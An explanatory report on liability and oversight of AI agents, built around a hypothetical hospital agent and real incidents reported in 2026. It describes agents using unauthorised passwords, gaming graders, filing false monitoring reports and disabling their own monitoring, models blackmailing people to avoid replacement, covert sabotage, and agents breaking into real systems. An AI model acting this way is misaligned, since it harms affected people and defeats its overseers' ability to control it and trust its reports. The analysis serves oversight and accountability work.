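A court can hold a company responsible for an AI system without finding anything wrong with the system's design. In 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which was against the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had been careless about the accuracy of its website, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

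Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss, which the European directive wouldn't cover. But the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the case concerned a wrong answer to a customer, not an action that nobody had authorised. The tribunal also treated the chatbot as part of a website, so the decision gives little support to the idea that the law must treat AI as an agent.

Employer liability goes further. If a delivery driver speeds to finish a round and hits a cyclist, the employer pays, even if it had told the driver not to speed, because the driver was doing the employer's work. By analogy, the hospital would pay for harm from the access workaround because the agent was installing an update for the hospital. The victim wouldn't need to find a defect or propose a safer design.

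There are two serious objections. The first is that an employer answers for a wrong that its employee committed, and software can't commit a legal wrong because it has no legal duties. The leading American summary of agency law, published in 2006, therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A legislature could remove this objection but not the second, which is that the hospital would be paying for a tendency that only vendor A can change. Some liability would still be useful, because the hospital can limit the agent's access and read its logs. But making it pay for everything would weaken the pressure on the company that trained the model, unless the hospital could recover the money from the vendors.

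Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, offer a way around the first objection. They point out that many laws make liability depend on intention, which AI agents don't have in the way people do. A company could then escape liability by using a program to do something that would be illegal if an employee did it on purpose. They propose judging an AI system's conduct by objective standards, such as reasonableness, and holding the people who design, deploy and use it responsible. For the false monitoring report, a court would ask whether the people involved took reasonable steps to keep such reports accurate, without having to decide whether the agent was lying.

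That is a good rule for compensation, because a patient suffers just as much from an honest mistake as from a lie. It is less useful for prevention, because an occasional error and a habit of concealment need different remedies. A court that doesn't ask which it is dealing with may order a remedy that the agent can get around. Courts also need a standard of comparison to decide what is "reasonable", and an agent that makes thousands of repairs a year may have no human equivalent.

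*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes letting courts use a list of factors to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. It draws on experiments in which agents kept pursuing a goal. People or companies would still be legally responsible. Courts could then consider the agent's own conduct, but judges would have to tell a persistent goal from a habit, which researchers find difficult even with full access to a model. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey the law. A rule against using other people's passwords would then apply to the agent before anyone was hurt. But a developer that can't train out a tendency to take passwords can't guarantee that an agent will obey the law.

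All of these proposals need a person or company to pay. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) summarises a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that earlier non-human legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols, always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, punish or replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable person in that role. The hospital doesn't have this problem, because its contracts name both vendors, but someone injured by an anonymous agent might.

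### The hospital's four failures in court

The table assumes that each failure eventually injures a patient. Without an injury, nobody has a product liability claim for any of these failures, including the tampered dependency.

| Test failure | US design-defect claim | European directive | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Access workaround | Good: blocking the login was a cheap alternative | Good: the claimant needn't show intent or an alternative design | Missing evidence: most workarounds injure nobody, so no court examines them |
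| (b) Playing to the grader | Difficult where the claimant must prove a better training method; easier in California | Fairly good, with help from the presumptions | Missing test: a court may see one bad repair and not the objective behind many |
| (c) False monitoring report | Possible if the agent shouldn't have been able to switch off its logging | Possible, but a presumption may depend on whether the law required logs | Missing evidence: the failure removes the records that a claimant needs |
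| (d) Tampered dependency | Possible if the product lacked reasonable security | Good against a company that built the package into its product | Missing owner: the attacker may be untraceable and the volunteers are exempt |

Supply-chain checks caught only the tampered dependency, but a product liability claim can reach all four failures. The claim over the access workaround may be the easiest to win. The result depends on whether someone was hurt and can prove the cause. This requirement is hardest to meet for the false monitoring report, because concealment makes victims less likely to learn that they have anything to sue over.

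The attacker who tampered with the dependency committed a crime, but under the directive that doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. Volunteers who give software away outside any business aren't liable for it. The hospital writes some of its own programs, and a company or institution that makes a product for its own use can count as a manufacturer. If the malicious package ended up in one of those programs, the injured patient might have a claim against the hospital.

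## Overseeing AI as an agent: what gets checked and what gets missed

An overseer who sees AI as an agent starts by asking what the system is trying to do, and checks its aims, access and honesty much as a hospital would check a new member of staff. A court can make vendor A pay for a failed repair without asking what its model was trying to do. Researchers were arguing about whether to see AI as an agent years before companies began selling AI agents.

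### Tools, agents and services

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky criticised the institute, a charity that studied the dangers of very capable AI, for assuming that such AI would be an agent. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought it could be a tool instead. Both kinds of system work out which action would score best on some measure. A tool then shows that action to a person, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, but the user does the driving. Karnofsky argued that it has no reason to trick anyone, and that a programmer could make a far more capable system work the same way by replacing the instruction to act with an instruction to display.

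This argument works best when programmers wrote the measure, as they did for the route planner, but nobody wrote the measure that vendor A's model learned in training. If the hospital runs its maintenance agent as a tool, the agent only proposes repairs and an engineer installs them. The agent can then no longer get around access limits by logging in with an engineer's password. But its repairs may still pass the tests and fail on real records, because the model learned to write such repairs before anyone gave it tools.

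A few years later, Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, predicted that people would keep turning tools into agents. One reason is speed. If a person has to approve every step, improving the software helps less and less:

Greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the time that the person takes)

If the agent drafts a repair in 5 minutes and an engineer spends 45 minutes checking it, even an instant agent would make the whole job only 1.11 times faster. Dropping the check instead would make it ten times faster. Gwern's other reason was that acting helps a system learn, because it can choose which data to collect and how to use its computing time. Gwern also doubted that human approval was much of a safeguard. A system's summary of its plan might leave out the most important drawback, and people check less as they come to trust the system.

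In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether advanced AI had to be a single agent with open-ended goals. Companies could instead build many services, each with a limited task. A translation service might need to know a lot about psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Agents would be one type of product among many. Drexler accepted that people would want some systems that plan and act, and that competition would push them to hand fast tactical decisions to machines.

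The market in 2026 partly fits both predictions. The agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued do most of a job without continuous direction, as Gwern expected, but companies often sell them for limited jobs, as Drexler expected. The hospital's agent is a service with a narrow purpose, but it still took a password so that it could finish an update by Monday. Limiting the agent's task reduces the damage it can do, but the hospital can't predict from that limit how the agent will behave within the task.

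### An employee, an insider or a representative

Overseers who think of AI as an agent can compare it to people in several positions. For example, an employer who wants to know what a recruit is trying to do looks at the recruit's past work and at what earlier jobs rewarded. For the maintenance agent, the hospital would ask vendor A how it scored the model in training and compare the agent's test results with its repairs on real records. These checks could reveal the problem of playing to the grader.

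A security officer worries about insiders, people who already have access and might misuse it. The officer checks what each person can access before considering their motives. With the agent, the officer would search its files for passwords that nobody meant to give it. This would expose the access workaround whatever the agent's aims.

A client expects a representative, such as a lawyer, to pass on bad news, including news of the lawyer's own mistakes. The hospital would therefore ask whether the agent would report its own failure. To find out, it has to compare the agent's reports with independent evidence, and that comparison would expose the false monitoring report.

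AI agents differ from people in ways that matter for these checks. Copies of the same model share the same weights, so a fault that one hospital finds probably affects every other customer, whereas vetting one nurse doesn't help a hospital assess the next. Vendor A can also replace the model overnight while the agent keeps its name and login, so the agent's record from last year, unlike a nurse's, may belong to a different model. The threat of dismissal or prosecution, which keeps many employees honest, may have little effect on a model's behavior.

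### Blackmail as a test of conduct

Managers often learn most about an employee when something goes wrong. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes a June 2025 experiment in which Anthropic tested 16 AI models in such a situation. The original version placed a model in a fictional company and let it read the internal email, which revealed that an engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The researchers had ruled out milder responses, so the model could either accept its replacement or use the affair to blackmail the engineer.

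Nolan gives results for five of the models. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

Anthropic's researchers also ran a control version in which nobody threatened to replace the model and its goal didn't conflict with the company's plans. The models almost never blackmailed anyone there, so the conflict seems to have caused the blackmail. In another version, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed someone in about 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and about 7% of those where it concluded it was in a test.

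An overseer with only a parts list or a product specification would have no reason to run this experiment, because none of the models was broken and no outsider had tampered with them.

### The case against contrived tests

Critics think that such experiments reveal more about the researchers' scenarios than about the models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of real language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without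 realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, which they say relies on striking anecdotes, lacks control conditions, and uses unclear theory and exaggerated language. They argue that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. If researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better, nobody worries when it wavers between them. But when the conflicting instructions are about finishing some maths problems or shutting itself down, people treat the same wavering as evidence of a threat to humanity.

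They accept some of the evidence. They agree, for example, that the model o3 was cheating in one study when it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a stronger program. But they object that the blackmail study shows what models can do under pressure and gives little indication of how often models would do it in ordinary use.

Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* collects several replies. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, confirmed that the team kept closing off harmless options, for example by adding that the chief executive was on a plane and couldn't be reached. But he pointed out that the models could always accept being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said the team had been open that this was a stress test. Nolan's article supports him, since it quoted the researchers' own warning that they had forced a choice "between failure and harm".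 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose study Summerfield and colleagues praised for its control condition, objected to being grouped with weaker work.

Few people dispute the critics' advice on method. Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, calls it hard to argue against and suspects that people disagree partly over how many of the studies deserve the criticism.

A simple equation shows how much an overseer can take from the blackmail results:

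Incidents per year = tasks per year × share of tasks that create such a conflict × share of conflicts in which the model does harm

The experiment estimates only how often an agent does harm once a conflict arises, and only for one kind of conflict. Suppose the hospital's agent does 10,000 tasks a year and would do harm in 96% of conflicts. If one task in 10,000 creates a conflict, the hospital should expect about one incident a year; if one in a million does, about one a century. The critics are right that nobody can forecast incidents from the 96% figure without knowing how common conflicts are. But a hospital can still use the result to decide which situations to keep the agent out of.

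Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster on stage without being one at home. This is a fair warning against inferring a model's deepest values from its behavior. It matters less to a buyer like the hospital, which bought the model for how it behaves at work. If the model takes passwords while acting as the hospital's assistant, the hospital has a problem whatever the model's deepest values are.

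Published tests also become less informative over time. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a rerun of the blackmail scenario, and a related one about corporate espionage, on four newer models. None of the models did anything harmful. Its preferred explanation is that the scenarios had been public for so long that developers' training now covers them. Only tests with unfamiliar scenarios can show whether the models have become safer in general or have just learned to refuse in these particular scenarios.

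### What the model is trying to do

Researchers could only guess at the model's aim in the blackmail scenario. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests directly for the aim of pleasing the grader, which was behind the hospital's failed repairs.

The researchers trained the model to believe its grader wanted something, because a capable model that was simply told this might recognise a trap and choose the answer that makes it look good. For each belief, they had a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news stories and textbook passages. These described what the grader and another authority preferred, but never how an AI had responded. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted a certain behaviour and the other authority opposed it, and a second copy learned the reverse.

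Gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader wants it) − (rate when the grader opposes it)

If the model ignores both authorities, the gap should be near zero. A positive gap means it sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the other authority.

Researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training. In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. Of the two authorities in the experiment, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, one wanted honesty and the other wanted the task finished at any cost.

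| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore honest mainly when it believed honesty would score well. Before the researchers trained any beliefs into it, it already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, which suggests it may have assumed from the start that finishing the task was what counted. A second experiment, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

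The researchers also tested harmless coding-style choices at four points in the training run. The model's tendency to follow the grader grew over the run, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed much less. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents. Redwood Research supplied two more models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. After one of them learned to cheat, its average gap in the grader's favour on a simple style choice rose from 33 points to 86. In the other, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

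The o3 results warrant caution because they come from one training run of one family of models, and neither version was the finished product OpenAI sold. The method also has limits. To check it, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority, and tried to identify which was which. They succeeded on short programming tasks, but on three other task sets the model trained to please users seemed to side slightly with the grader. They attribute this to that model's weak training rather than to the method. They also had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in an unfamiliar model might mean only that its new beliefs hadn't taken hold.

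For the hospital, this is the closest thing yet to a test for playing to the grader, because it can distinguish a model whose goal is working code from one whose goal is a high score. But the hospital can't run the test itself, because it requires retraining copies of the model, which only vendor A can do if it doesn't share the weights. If the hospital suspects the problem, it can ask vendor A for the result, but it needs someone on staff who knows the test exists.

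Cheating is easier to observe than the aim behind it. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. This shows that models readily exploit flawed tests, but a model can learn a few ways to cheat without having a general aim of pleasing its grader.

### Whether it would report its own failure

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked at what models do after a manager overrules them. In one scenario, a model worked as a research agent in an AI laboratory and had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project leader rejected the objection and scheduled the experiment. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file the experiment needed with one full of zeros. The experiment ran, changed nothing, and appeared to succeed. In its summary, the model listed the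 experiment as completed and did not mention that it had replaced the file.

The project leader then asked whether the run had used the approved file and whether the summary had left out any changes, and the model disclosed what it had done. An engineer at the hospital might also learn more by asking "What did you change that isn't in your report?" than by asking whether monitoring is on. But a single disclosure doesn't show that models usually answer such questions truthfully.

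The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an action once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, blocked or altered the experiment in 13 runs but told the team each time. A supervisor would want to distinguish open from hidden interference, because a team can respond to an agent that openly disobeys.

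These figures aren't a reliable way to rank the models. A model with 20 clean runs could still have a true sabotage rate of about 14%, and the researchers had refined the scenario using some of the models they tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of that model's runs, its output also included a remark that it might be in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed sabotage in tests of four leading models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. So covert sabotage by current models is possible, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it is typical.

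A second scenario shows why an overseer has to decide whom an agent represents. GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company. His files showed that he had transferred $35,000 to himself, and his lawyer had told him not to announce a payout to investors until she approved the figure. GPT-5.5 followed his instructions to send investors the unapproved figure and later to remove the line about the transfer. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. In another run, it discovered the fraud, told the lawyer, and warned investors after Marcus ordered it to stop.

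The first run looks better if the standard is loyalty to the user, and the second looks better if it is honesty towards the people affected. A hospital that writes "the agent must act in our interests" into its policy hasn't settled whether the agent should warn patients about a fault the hospital would prefer to keep quiet.

### Safety laws that name loss of control and deception

Some rules for the largest AI developers treat AI as an agent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Such incidents include a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" and a loss of control that causes injury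 or death.

The deception rule applies even when no one is hurt, which closes one of the gaps in product liability. SB 53 also requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only in-house. This requirement answers Leicht's complaint about product rules, at least in California and for the largest firms.

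But the deception rule has narrow conditions. The deception must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it. That exemption is sensible, since researchers might otherwise avoid looking for deception, but it means developers needn't report results like those from the blackmail study as incidents. Finally, the model must deceive its developer. The hospital's agent deceived a customer, so the false monitoring report would fall outside the rule even if the danger were much greater.

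New York's RAISE Act originally had broader wording. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. That closely matches the access workaround, except for the scale of the harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

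The European Union put similar ideas in a product law. Its AI Act follows the EU's usual approach to product safety, but adds separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet those duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. One risk they must assess under the code is loss of control, which it describes as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible sources include deception by the model and resistance to changes in its goals. As Transformer notes, developers that follow the code must carry out "state-of-the-art model evaluations", so the dispute over contrived tests affects what counts as compliance.

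| Rule | Agent-like failure it names | Would it cover the hospital's false report? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Deceiving the developer to defeat its controls; loss of control | No: the agent deceived a customer, and catastrophe wasn't at stake |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Acting without a user's request | Only if it showed an increased risk of critical harm |
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control, including through deception | Not as an individual incident, but vendor A might have to assess the tendency behind it |

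The European code is strong evidence that a product law can deal with goals and deception. Officials added a heading for them and assigned responsibility for them, but couldn't add a dependable test. None of the three sets of rules covers the hospital's smaller failures.

### What a supervisor of agents overlooks

Every check on the agent's conduct misses the tampered dependency, because the agent did only what the hospital asked. The malicious code might then use the agent's account to copy patient records. An investigator who already suspects the agent could conclude that it stole them.

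| Test failure | Check that could reveal it | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Access workaround | Search for everything the agent can reach, and see what it does when blocked | Few, if the hospital looks in advance |
| (b) Playing to the grader | Train opposite beliefs about the grader into copies of the model | Missing owner: only vendor A can run the test, and nobody makes it |
| (c) False monitoring report | Compare the agent's reports with separate records | Missing evidence if the agent controls the records |
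| (d) Tampered dependency | None: the agent's conduct is faultless | Missing category |

An organization can overlook suppliers' duties in the same way. A hospital that treats the agent as a member of staff may write it a code of conduct and appoint a manager for it, but forget to ask how quickly vendor B must fix security flaws, because employees don't come with maintenance contracts.

Ordinary defects are also easy to mistake for bad conduct. Suppose the agent reads an old copy of a status page and wrongly reports that monitoring is on. A manager who sees this as a lie might restrict the agent's permissions or ask vendor A to retrain the model. The status page would stay out of date and mislead the next engineer who read it. In Dennett's terms, the repairman's view of the machine is the useful one here.

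Talk of agents "going rogue" can also shield companies from blame. In the access workaround, an engineer left a password in an old file, the hospital set a tight deadline, and vendor B sold an agent that could log in with a password nobody had issued to it. "The agent took a password" is accurate but leaves out the engineer, the hospital and the vendor. The "AI employee" label had a similar effect on some managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues. Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's advice.

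Overseers can describe an agent's conduct and still hold a company responsible for it. SB 53 does this by requiring the developer to report what its model did. Refusing to describe the conduct wouldn't necessarily make the company more accountable, since a vendor could then present each false report by the agent as an isolated bug. The protection comes from a rule that specifies both the failure and the company responsible for it.

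The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect it to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did. They argue that companies have strong reasons not to give important work to a system that hasn't proved reliable on less important work. They acknowledge that models sometimes behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, but treat this as an engineering problem, and note that developers have an advantage because they can examine a model's internals.

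Much of this advice is compatible with the checks described here, and a hospital that starts the agent on minor repairs and extends its access slowly is following it. But the agent's record can prove reliability only if the record is informative. The late version of o3 would have built up an excellent record for honesty as long as it believed that its grader rewarded honesty. Developers can look inside models for signs of this, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes cases where they found some, but a hospital that rents a model can't look inside it.

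In a 2021 article for the Brookings Institution, the roboticist Cindy Grimm warned that saying a machine "sees" or "recognises" something leads people to expect human abilities that it lacks. Words such as "lie" and "want" carry the same risk, and could lead a hospital committee to imagine a scheming employee when it is dealing with a badly trained model. Such words are hard to avoid entirely, because any definition of strategic deception has to mention what the deceiver is trying to do. An overseer can avoid most of the problem by recording what the agent did before interpreting it. A record such as "The agent reported that monitoring was on at 9.05; the log server had received nothing since 2.10" is useful to an investigator whatever the cause turns out to be.

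Others, including Margaryan, hold that AI is only a tool, whatever it appears to do. That view keeps attention on the people who build and use AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can't make a model a docile tool just by wishing, and that training for harder tasks tends to make models behave more like agents. People can reasonably doubt that this trend will continue, but the checks don't depend on it. Someone who is certain that the hospital's agent is a tool can still search its files for stray passwords and ask vendor A how much the model's honesty changes with its beliefs about the grader.

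## How each frame handles recorded incidents

The hospital and its maintenance agent are invented, so their failures fit the frames more neatly than real incidents do. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, and an Australian minister released the government's correspondence about one of the break-ins.

### Scoring a frame against an incident

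For each frame, this section assumes a competent overseer inside the company that runs the AI system, who uses only that frame's usual checks shortly before the incident. In the supply-chain frame, those checks are bills of materials, signatures and supplier vetting. In the component frame, the overseer lists the parts and how each could fail. In the product frame, the overseer uses a specification, an acceptance test and a record of defects. In the agent frame, the overseer asks what the system can reach, how it acts when blocked, and whether its reports match separate records.

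A frame scores one point for each of the four gaps it avoids: a missing category, a missing test, missing evidence and a missing owner. It gets the point for a test only if a check in use at the time would probably have revealed the problem before or as it happened.

The scores are judgements, and hindsight makes them too generous, because after reading about a break-in it is easy to think of a check that would have stopped it. Four sets of incidents are also far too few for statistical analysis.

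How these cases were found is a bigger problem. OpenAI and Anthropic found their break-ins by reviewing records of what their agents had done, which is an agent-frame check, so the sample is less likely to include incidents that this check can't detect. When a scanner blocks a malicious package, it rarely makes the news, so few of the supply-chain frame's successes are counted.

### From a research task to Medicare's files

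In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

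OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. The model had read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said there was no evidence that it had seen personal information.

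This resembles the hospital's access workaround. The agent had an ordinary assignment, one route was closed, and it took another that nobody had authorised.

It took about three months for the news to reach the prime minister's office.

| Period | Length | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Nobody, though OpenAI had a record of the run |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
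| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI, joined by Services Australia on 11 September and the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-intelligence agency, on 15 September |

Each delay had a different cause. OpenAI had evidence of the break-in but didn't look at it until it reviewed billions of old runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. A different view of AI would have shortened this delay only if it had led OpenAI to check the records sooner.

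The second delay was in disclosure. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared early findings. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that, after a separate incident, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. A company can know that its agent misbehaved and still have no rule about whom to inform or by when.

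OpenAI's description of the incident may have contributed to the third delay. The company reported a "security vulnerability" in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and that wording points to a fault in Services Australia's website. Staff read the email about 36 hours later, spent the next working days confirming the weakness, and began strengthening the site, which was a competent response to a faulty component. But OpenAI had also offered a briefing, and Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia first asked the company for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email.

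The email said that an OpenAI model had found the weakness, so anyone reading it could have asked why. Office routine could explain the delay just as well, since the team checked the inbox once a day and a weekend fell in between.

Later descriptions and remedies were broader. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised, called the break-in "a new kind of cyber incident", and promised stronger safeguards and help with Australia's cyber defences. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company would also set up an Australian task force.

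The Australian government treated the break-in as a gap in its own preparations as well as a failure by OpenAI. The topics in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* include reporting obligations, criminal offences and communication between agencies, as well as expectations for safe AI development. The incident has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, planned for 2027.

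### Claude models outside their tests

Anthropic's incidents began in "capture the flag" cybersecurity exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's July review of 141,006 test runs. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and continued after recognising in its written reasoning that the company was real. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped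 when it concluded that the target was real. A later search found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Claude Mythos 5 committed the most serious misconduct. A document in its exercise contained instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and wait for the target to download it. Registering required an email address, and the model tried hard to get one, even looking for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

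Early in the run, the model reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could access was probably simulated, and never seriously reconsidered that conclusion.

### Two explanations of the same transcripts

On 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic therefore planned to secure its test environments, monitor runs more closely and check its vendors more rigorously. It also thought the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were in scope.

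A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which classed the models' conduct as misaligned. It named the two problems "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and "recklessness". Anthropic's remedies now addressed the models themselves, adding tests with no permitted solution and expanding training that rewards a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle.

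The July explanation relied on the models' written reasoning, where the internet was repeatedly described as a simulation. Anthropic later acknowledged that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. The hospital's engineer made a similar mistake by asking the agent whether monitoring was on.

For the September assessment, researchers tested that reasoning by showing other copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time, and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as real, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% in its reasoning during the incident.

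The researchers also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. Its reasoning then included the possibility that the target was real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. A line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

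In another experiment relevant to the July proposal to explain the scope of the exercise, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since reading it. The full run lasted 1,881 actions. A clear rule at the start might work better than a reminder to a model that has already gone out of scope, but these results don't justify relying on instructions alone. The July explanation fits Opus 4.7 better, because signs that nobody had authorised the attack made that model much less likely to continue.

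Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had switched on internet access deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. A misconfiguration could not explain those actions. Closing the connection would have prevented Anthropic's own incidents, but it wouldn't have changed what the model tends to do on the internet.

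Anthropic assessed the same transcripts twice, explained them differently each time, and chose different remedies. This is close to a comparison that would isolate the effect of a frame, but Anthropic also had six more weeks and better methods for the second assessment, and the first report was a deliberately quick disclosure. The change in remedies is therefore good evidence that an explanation affects what people fix, but weaker evidence that the way Anthropic saw AI caused the first explanation.

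### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation.

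This is a real case like the hospital's false monitoring report, but a person had given each agent an instruction. Someone who sees AI as a tool could therefore argue that the instruction was unclear and its author made a mistake. That would at least partly explain the weakened monitoring, but not the denial, because nobody had asked for a false answer.

OpenAI's uncertainty matters for the long-term remedy. An agent that persists too much needs training in when to stop, but one that conceals its actions may also defeat the test of whether that training worked. In either case, the immediate precaution is the same as at the hospital, which is to ensure that the agent cannot access the monitoring.

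### The Binance theft

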